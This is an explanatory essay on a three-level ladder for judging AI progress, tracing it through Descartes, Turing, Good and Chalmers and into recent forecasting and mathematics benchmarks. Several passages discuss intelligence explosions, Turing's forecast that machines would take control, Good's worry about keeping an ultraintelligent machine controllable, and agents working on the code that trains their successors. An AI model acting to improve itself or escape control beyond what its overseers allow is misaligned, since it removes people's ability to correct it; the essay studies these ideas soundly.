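# Animal-level, Turing-test-level and self-improving AI: a three-level ladder for judging progress

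## The three levels and where the idea comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that normally takes human intelligence. One simple scheme for judging its progress has three levels. At the animal level, a machine does routine tasks. At the Turing-test level, it holds an open-ended conversation as a human would. At the self-improving level, it programs and improves itself, in any domain. The scheme has no known inventor. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom were addressing other questions, and the oldest part dates from 1637.

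Two arguments rely on the ladder. One is about how far machines have come and what to expect next. The other is about human exceptionalism, the claim that human minds differ in kind, and not only in degree, from those of animals, machines or both. Both arguments depend on exactly what a machine has to do to reach each level.

### What each level demands

The animal level has two readings. On the routine-task reading, a machine passes if it does repeatable jobs without supervision. A machine that works only in a demonstration, or that needs a person to step in every few minutes, does not pass. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer, described this kind of routine work in his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that most commercial machinery does one specific job quickly and reliably, often repeating the same series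 of operations.

On the animal-competence reading, the machine must perceive, move and adapt as well as an animal does. A robot would pass if it could find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen or wood, deal with what it encountered and recover from a slip. A rehearsed run over a mapped course would not count. The choice of animal also matters, since an ant and an ape set very different standards.

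These readings can give opposite verdicts on the same candidate. A dishwasher does its job unsupervised but is less able to deal with its surroundings than a beetle. A squirrel deals with its surroundings well but could not do a job in a bottling plant. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of embodiment, meaning a body that acts in the world, and to an apparent lack of awareness. If so, a chatbot might handle a great deal of routine office work and still fall short of the animal level on the competence reading.

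A machine reaches the Turing-test level if judges do no better than guessing, over many conversations, at whether they are talking to a machine or a human. The judges know that they may be talking to a machine, and they can pick any subject and change it at any time. Fooling someone who suspects nothing does not count, nor does talking fluently on one prepared topic. Excellent exam results don't count either, because answers that are too good can also reveal that it is a machine.

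A machine reaches the self-improving level when it can write and improve its own program in any domain, without humans choosing the problems or the methods. Self-programming differs from learning within a fixed design because the system changes its own code, training or design. An email filter that gets better at spotting spam is learning. It would be programming itself if it found that its way of reading messages was poor, devised another, tested it and switched over. Even that would fall short of this level, which requires the same ability across subjects that the designers did not fix in advance. The level does not require recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement, because a machine could improve itself in every domain and still plateau.

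### Descartes and the machine ape

The lower part of the ladder goes back to the French philosopher René Descartes, who thought of animal bodies as a superior kind of clockwork. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he imagined a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, and argued that nobody could tell it from the animal. But he said two tests would always expose a machine in human shape. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* calls them the language test and the action test, and sets out the passages in Massey's translation.

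In his language test, Descartes could easily imagine a machine that uttered fitting words, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he thought a machine could never keep arranging words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest human can.

The action test concerns everything else. A machine might do many things as well as a human or better, but it would fail at others, and the failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used on every occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. Life presents far more occasions than any machine could have arrangements for, so he thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes,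 for a machine to act in all of them as reason lets humans act.

Descartes's premise about arrangements is the weak one. Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can, given the right program, mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job. Because one set of parts can now serve an unlimited number of purposes, Descartes's particular reason for saying that a machine cannot reason no longer holds, though this does not prove that a computer can.

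Descartes applied the same tests to animals. He observed that magpies and parrots can utter words but do not show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own. Some animals outdo humans at particular tasks, but so does a clock, which measures time better than a person can. He took excelling at only some tasks as a sign of having no reason at all. He therefore saw a single gap, with animals and machines on one side and humans on the other. The ladder adapts his ideas but does not keep this gap. The machine ape became the animal level, when that level is read as a measure of competence. The language test became the Turing-test level, and the action test survives in the words "in any domain" at the top level. Self-improvement plays no part in his argument.

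### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. It starts as a party game for three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. C questions both, and their answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C. Then a machine takes the part of A. Turing's new question was whether C would choose wrongly as often as when the game is between a man and a woman. Later in the paper he gave the part of B to a man, and most later versions just set a machine against a human.

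Turing deliberately left the body out of the game because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. So the game does not test the lower level if that level means animal competence, and a machine could in principle win without ever having encountered a physical object. He also saw that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine has to make deliberate mistakes in its sums to pass for a man. He granted that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what humans do, and replied that this objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well. In his view, then, playing well is sufficient for thinking, which leaves open what failure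 means.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Such a machine would deceive the interrogator at least three times in ten. That is well short of being indistinguishable from a person, since an interrogator who simply guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

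*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, objects that Turing left open how many observers a machine must convince, how qualified they should be, for how long and on how many occasions. The complaint is fair about Turing's criterion but less so about his forecast, which specifies an average interrogator and five minutes. Turing meant those figures as a prediction, but later readers treated them as a pass mark. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion, he changed the set-up to a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. Language models have since passed some versions of the game, and it matters a good deal which version a machine has passed.

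### The child machine, and machines that design machines

Turing estimated that a program able to play the imitation game would need roughly a billion digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily at that rate would take about fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker way, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

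Turing split the work into writing a child program and teaching it. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but each conveys very little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving instructions. Turing had already taught a small child machine a few things, but he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

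Turing's child machine comes close to the self-improving level without reaching it. He asked how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are lesser ones with only temporary validity, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The child machine therefore learns within a fixed design, and the experimenter still decides what counts as better and redesigns it.

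In the 1951 talk, Turing also warned that an experimenter could pass off design as learning by arranging a machine's experiences so that they automatically built up a structure planned beforehand. He called this a gross form of cheating. To prevent it, he proposed giving the teaching to a schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings, while the mechanic who built the machine kept it running and took no part in the lessons. Any claim of self-improvement today raises a similar question about how much of the improvement came from people.

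The top level of the ladder came from asking what happens once machines can work on machines. In 1950 Turing wrote that a computer might help to make up its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing its own results. He thought this would be possible in the near future. He also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are like the small pile and produce on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few are "supercritical" and produce whole theories. He placed animal minds very definitely below the critical size. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but admitted that the analogy was not an argument.

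A year later, Turing went further, saying that once the machine thinking method had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. According to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, included self-improvement among the subjects for study. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave runaway self-improvement its usual name, the intelligence explosion. By Hall's account, attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and sceptics called the hope of doing so the bootstrap fallacy. His assessment predates large language models, the neural networks trained to predict text on which today's chatbots run, so it covers only the older methods.

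### Four machines on the ladder

The table applies the definitions to four familiar machines. The AI agent in the last row is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and run in a loop so it can carry out multi-step tasks.

| Machine | Routine tasks | Animal competence | Open conversation | Improving itself in any domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
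| Chess engine | Yes, one task | No | No | No |
| ELIZA (1966) | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Current AI agent | Disputed | No, without a robot body | Disputed | Disputed |

On the routine-task reading, a thermostat has reached the animal level, because it holds a room at twenty degrees for years without supervision. Descartes's clock would qualify too. To be meaningful, the lowest level has to require a range of jobs, or a job with some variety in it, and the usual wording requires neither.

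IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* attributes the win mainly to speed, because the computer could search billions of moves while a human searched perhaps hundreds. On the ladder, Deep Blue's chess counts as one repeatable task done extremely well, even though chess looks far from routine when a human plays it. AlphaZero, a later program, is harder to place because it learned chess by playing against itself and improved enormously with no human games to copy. But DeepMind chose the games, the measure of success and the learning procedure, so AlphaZero belongs with the machines that learn within a fixed design.

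Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, then used a rule attached to the keyword to take the sentence apart and reassemble it as a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. When it found no keyword, it gave a stock remark. In its best-known script, ELIZA played a psychotherapist, a role that suited the program because a therapist can turn every statement back on the speaker without knowing anything about the world. Some users confided in it and believed it understood them.

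That does not count as passing the Turing-test level, because those users were not trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine. ELIZA closely resembles Descartes's automaton that speaks when touched in the right place. Turing had also described how such a machine would fail. It would keep making the same sort of mistake, and nobody could argue it out of doing so. It is harder to say whether ELIZA did routine work, because it ran unattended but had no job that it could finish or get wrong.

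Almost every judgment about the agent is disputed. It can do many office and programming tasks, but people disagree about how reliable it must be to count as working "without supervision". It converses fluently on any subject, but whether it passes the Turing test depends on the judges, the time they have and the instructions the agent received. At the top level, the dispute is about who is in charge. A developer can set an agent to work on the code that trains its successor. If the developer picked the problem and decides whether to keep the result, then on the strict definition the agent is helping humans to improve AI. Others would say that this definition is too strict, since human engineers also work on problems somebody else picked.

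### What a forecaster wants from a ladder

Other ladders exist. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and then criticises the familiar scale from narrow AI, which performs a fixed set of tasks, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level across a wide range of domains, to superintelligence, which exceeds humans in practically all of them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of the book *Beyond AI*, names its stages with Greek prepositions, starting from "hypohuman", to show how each level compares with the others and with human intelligence. *Levels of AGI* (2023) makes a more practical case that levels help people identify goals, predictions and risks, and say how far AI has progressed.

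A forecaster needs levels that come in a reliable order, testable thresholds, and warning of what comes next. The three-level ladder meets all of these needs unevenly. Its order holds on the routine-task reading, since thermostats came long before chatbots, but looks doubtful on the competence reading, since chatbots arrived before any robot with the all-round abilities of a rat. The order of the top two levels isn't guaranteed either, because a program very good at AI engineering could conceivably begin to improve itself while still hopeless at passing for a human. Only the Turing-test level has anything like an agreed procedure for testing its threshold, and even there people argue about the pass mark.

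Warning of the next level is the hardest thing for a ladder to provide, and for many people it is the main reason to want one. Reaching one level gives warning of the next only if both depend on the same abilities. Forecasters could learn almost nothing about conversation from Deep Blue's victory at chess. Conversation and programming may be more closely related, because a language model produces both in the same way, but that is true of one method of building AI and doesn't follow from the ladder itself.

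People who accept these definitions still disagree about the ladder. Some expect machines to pass every level. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport sees no logical reason why AI should not eventually match human intelligence, since no proof that cognition lies beyond computation has won general acceptance. Others, including Selmer Bringsjord, Rapaport's opponent in that planned debate book, hold that machines cannot reproduce something in human thought, which would put the top level out of their reach. Roboticists in the tradition of Hans Moravec regard the animal level as the hardest, because perception and movement have been evolving for far longer than abstract thought. Still others reject the idea that intelligence has a single ladder, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* does.

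## The case that machines will pass all three levels

The case that machines will pass all three levels rests on two claims. The first is that machines can do human thinking, so they can at least match humans. The second is that designing machines is a kind of thinking, so machines that match humans can take over the work of improving machines. Turing held both views by 1951. I. J. Good turned the second into an argument in 1965, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption on which that argument depends.

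### Turing's radio talk

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing rejected the common view that you cannot make a machine think for you. He claimed that people could build machines that simulate the human mind very closely. Such machines would make mistakes, and would sometimes say something new and interesting. He did not want to eliminate the mistakes, because he thought that a mathematician who can find an entirely new method is bound to make some errors too.

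Near the end of his talk, Turing supposed for the sake of argument that someone had built these machines. He thought they would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. Neither reason involves a machine changing its own design. Machines that learn for longer than a human lifetime and share what they learn could overtake humans without reaching the self-improving level. The talk was a forecast, though, and Turing offered little to show that the machines would keep getting better.

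### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war. He published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965, although Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper that Good wrote in 1959. The argument is short:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
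2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

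The premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity is hard to deny, but it covers only design. Somebody or something still has to build and test the new machine, which takes time however clever the designer is.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains how an intelligence explosion is supposed to start. Suppose humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any they could have produced, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, which gives an endless series of better machines. The argument does not establish how much better each one is, and if the improvements shrink quickly enough, the series approaches a ceiling.

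Good's argument assumes, but doesn't establish, that people can build a machine that surpasses everyone at everything intellectual. That premise matters most to the ladder, because such a machine would have the abilities that the top two levels require before the explosion begins. Good expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. He also thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but engineers have made a lot of progress with less of that understanding than he expected.

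### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers defined "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualified every step with "absent defeaters", because a war or a decision to stop could prevent any of them.

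Chalmers had two main arguments that people will build AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the brain does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to manage it faster. You can resist these arguments by holding that something in the brain isn't mechanical, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Doubts about whether a machine would really understand anything don't affect them, because Chalmers stipulated that he was measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, as the ladder does.

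Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to get more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately just reproduces the same brain. Machine learning looks extendible, since people can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Chalmers's view has held up well on this point, because developers have spent years making language models more capable by training larger networks on more data.

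The step from AI+ to AI++ formalises Good's argument. Chalmers calls the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator δ. If each machine can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. He suggests treating δ as a ratio, so that the gains multiply. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold gain would take about fifty generations.

The argument works only if each machine in the series can design a more intelligent one. Chalmers therefore relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail if humans are already close to the upper limit of intelligence, if being more intelligent doesn't make a system a better designer, or if returns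 diminish, with a 10 per cent gain leading to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these problems. He replied that, even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to make a huge difference to the results, and gave the example of Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, and worked when nobody had yet designed a modern computer. If the easiest discoveries come first, equally able people will get less for their effort later. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case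 for scepticism. Even if Thorstad is right, a machine could still reach the self-improving level, which doesn't require an explosion.

Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't assume general intelligence exists. It needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, and he suggested programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and each gain carries over into the next program, then programming ability will grow explosively. Any other ability that rises with it will do the same. He says it is an open question how many abilities would. This matters because the top level requires self-improvement "in any domain", and a machine could become a superb programmer without getting better at diplomacy or medicine.

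In principle, the process could start with a system much less intelligent than a human, provided that the system could design a better one, so a machine might skip the Turing-test level. Chalmers acknowledged this possibility but thought it wasn't obvious that any such system exists.

In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines might be unwilling to build more intelligent successors, or might actively prevent others from doing so.

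### Claims that machines are already partway up

Some people think that machines have already passed the lower levels. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that AI had reached the animal level. He held that the total computation used in learning, whether to train a neural network or by an animal's brain, largely predicts how capable the result will be. By that measure, the largest networks already matched some animals. Cannell meant that they were roughly equal in ability and economic value, not that anyone could reproduce an animal's brain. He thought that a direct model of even a honey bee's brain might arrive after AGI, because there is little money in making one.

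Cannell said that networks already performed as well as the human visual cortex at image recognition. Critics replied that labeling images is a small part of what an animal does with its eyes, and that a test allowing for the flexibility of a real cat or raven would give a different answer. His measure also counts the computation put into a system, although the animal level concerns what the system can do. For example, a network could be trained to play Go using as much computation as a cat's brain performs in its lifetime and still be unable to catch a mouse.

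Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a bolder claim in a comment that Nature published in February 2026. They are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a philosopher who also works in data science. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they assessed three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

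| Tier | Evidence | Do leading models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman tier for general intelligence, because few humans would meet it either. They also say that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master everything or work the way a human brain does.

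Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from evidence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what you observe. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. People judge each other by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

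In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that such an inference has to take account of all the evidence, including what is producing the behaviour. When you hear a person talk sensibly, you already know that a human brain is producing the speech, but you don't know that about a computer. His example was an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, which would produce the right behaviour with no intelligence.

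The look-up table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues claim only that such answers are evidence of it. Maudlin is right, however, that a machine's history and workings are evidence too, so the comparison with other people doesn't settle the matter by itself. The dispute has less effect on the ladder, because its levels specify only what a machine has to do. Among other philosophers, Edward Feser rejects the comment's conclusion, while P. D. Magnus says in *Turing cycles* (2026) that his bigger problem is with the question.

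Even if Chen and colleagues are entirely right, they haven't shown that a machine has reached the top of the ladder. Their highest tier is about superhuman achievement and doesn't mention self-improvement. A machine could revolutionise physics without altering its own code, and altering its code many times wouldn't guarantee an important discovery. They also accept, in a passage that another commenter at Daily Nous quotes, that present models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They regard this as irrelevant to intelligence, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. But the lack of independent goals is relevant to the self-improving level, where no human chooses the problems.

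### How far apart the levels are

People who agree that machines will pass all three levels still disagree about how long each step will take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for his warnings about superintelligence, argued that the gap between animals and humans is immense, while the gap between dull and brilliant humans is tiny. He also took up Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and treated it as a question of what a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

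Scott Alexander explained the claim about distance in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. All humans have nearly the same brain, and most of the evolution that produced it happened before there were any humans. A forecaster might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the time between these steps depends on the effort they take, though, AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Passing the Turing-test level would then give almost no warning of what comes next.

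At first, Go seemed to support Yudkowsky. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old only with a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, looked at longer records and reached a different conclusion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how well each will do against the other. Human ratings run from about 800, for a beginner, to a record of 2882. The first complete chess program played at about 800 in 1957 and Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. Grace didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov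 as the end point, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs were already better than human beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a later version beat that AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games. Go programs therefore took more than thirty years to cross the human range. The starting dates for both chess and Go are uncertain, because the chess figure comes from a book by Moravec that gives no source for it, and the early Go ratings are informed guesses. But even if the dates were off by ten years, programs in both games would still have spent decades within the human range.

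In chess, the best program's rating rose by an average of 40 to 50 Elo points a year while it was crossing the human range, and at about the same rate over the fourteen years after it passed the best humans. Progress doesn't seem to have changed pace at the top of the human range, although the later ratings come mostly from machines playing other machines.

Programs have crossed the range of human skill much faster on some tasks than on others. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft, but only three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one at classifying images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

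### Attempts to reconcile Yudkowsky and Grace

Grace's own explanation is that random harmful mutations make some brains work less well than others, so humans might differ a lot in ability even though their brains follow almost the same design. Breaking a part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to improve one that works. Alexander thought Grace's account left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

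Alexander then suggested that human brains are not built for chess. He imagined a child with a powerful computer that only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with the best players using more of the brain's real power. If so, you can learn little about what a human brain can do from a weak chess player. Alexander saw driving as a problem for this idea, because it uses abilities that brains do seem to be built for. In 2017 self-driving cars appeared to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads, but it took them years.

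Another possibility is that machines that seem to be at a human level are usually better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but handle icy roads worse than a person, so its average ability falls in the human range. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average falls there so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, which would explain much of the coincidence.

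Alexander's last suggestion was that humans really do vary enormously in intelligence. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the least able human might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of a machine's progress would then take place within the human range, as it did in chess. He also found this worrying, because if evolution raised intelligence that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design is right.

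A chess rating also reflects years of practice as well as talent, so the gap between a beginner and a champion may be a poor measure of the range of human intelligence. A reader made this point in reply to *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015). Grace gave reasons why general AI might progress faster than game programs had. She estimated, very roughly, that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 Elo points, while doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60. If AI scaled more like brains, it could cross the human range sooner, but she left the question open.

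### What language models add to the dispute

Language models have crossed much of the human range in mathematics in years rather than decades. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation far better than the history of chess does. Progress was fast partly because developers spent much more on computation, and it may slow if they can't keep increasing their spending at that rate.

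Progress has also been uneven, which fits Alexander's point about mixed abilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software jobs when the result is easy to check. It does less well when clever ideas matter and making small changes and testing them isn't enough. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, argues that AI advances fastest where people find unnatural ways of doing things, which fits the idea that brains are poorly suited to chess. An exam score can therefore rise quickly while other abilities lag behind, including some that a self-improving machine would need.

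The distance from expert programming to superhuman research may be much greater. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecasting scenario, includes estimates of how long each further step would take without help from the more advanced AI systems. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* gives these as 3.4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and another 19 years to a superintelligent one. The estimates rely on educated guesswork. The scenario itself moves much faster because it assumes that machines will do more and more of the research and speed it up. So its forecasters could agree with Grace that much work remains within and just above the human range, and still expect machines to get through it quickly. How quickly they do so depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which is the subject of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

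## The case that machines cannot reach the top level

Good and Chalmers both assumed that a machine could do whatever thinking goes into designing machines. People disputed this before anyone had built a computer. Some objectors say a machine could never do certain things, such as have an original idea or see that a particular mathematical statement is true. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle in his Chinese room argument, accept that a machine might do everything a person does but deny that it would understand any of it.

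The ladder measures only behaviour, so a forecaster can set aside objections about whether machines understand, even strong ones. But if any objection about what machines can do is right, machines may never reach the top level.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If the same is true of every computer, no machine can reach the self-improving level, because a machine at that level would have to come up with designs its makers had not thought of.

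Turing replied to Lovelace in the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that machines could think for themselves, but a lack of evidence in 1843 doesn't show that they can't. He also wondered whether people ever originate anything, since work that seems original may have grown out of what a teacher taught or may follow from well-known general principles.

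Turing thought a slightly better objection was that a machine can never take people by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had rushed his own calculations. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He thought one could say the same about a surprise from another person or a book.

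Turing's most useful point was that knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it, though people tend to assume it does. You can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without knowing whether White can force a win, and a programmer can know every line of a program without knowing what it will produce. So people can order a machine to look for something without knowing what it will find. The times machines surprised Turing himself are poor evidence, though, since he could have avoided the surprises by doing his sums carefully. A result that nobody had managed to work out would be much more convincing.

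### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, complained that Turing's test encourages trickery, because people who build programs to pass it know they are only trying to fool the judges. They proposed a test that a machine passes if it produces something and its makers cannot explain how it did so from its design, stored knowledge and basic functions. The machine must be able to repeat the process, and the result must not come from a hardware fault.

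Most programs that seem creative fail. Bringsjord and Ferrucci built one, BRUTUS, that wrote short stories about betrayal, and they could explain where the stories came from.

Language models are harder to judge because the result depends on what counts as an explanation. Their developers can describe how training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but nobody can fully trace a particular sentence back through those numbers. If the general description is enough, no language model will pass, but neither would a person, since anyone's ideas could be explained just as generally by their brain and education. If the makers have to trace every step, even a modest network that sorts photographs might pass, although it originates nothing.

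If researchers found a better way of studying networks, a machine that passed the test last year might also fail it this year, even though neither the machine nor its output had changed. The test therefore measures how well people understand a machine rather than how original the machine is.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems test Lovelace's objection more directly, because programmers cannot give a machine a proof that no one has found. An AI result counts against the objection only if the problem was really unsolved, the proof is correct, and people did not supply the main idea.

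An early claim that AI had solved open mathematical problems came in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems on a website, corrected him. Bloom listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and the model had only found papers that he had missed.

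A better case came three months later, when GPT-5.2 Pro helped Neel Somani solve Erdős problem 281. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that its proof was rather different from earlier ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* adds that attempts recorded in a database succeeded only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, mostly on the easier problems.

Tao has also explained why such successes are hard to interpret, and Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose what the attempts cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

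Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, designed a set of problems to address most of these complaints. Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems that he considered important and difficult, all open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could use an offline library of mathematics papers, but had no internet connection or human guidance. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

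Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 by finding a counterexample, and proved another for $247. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

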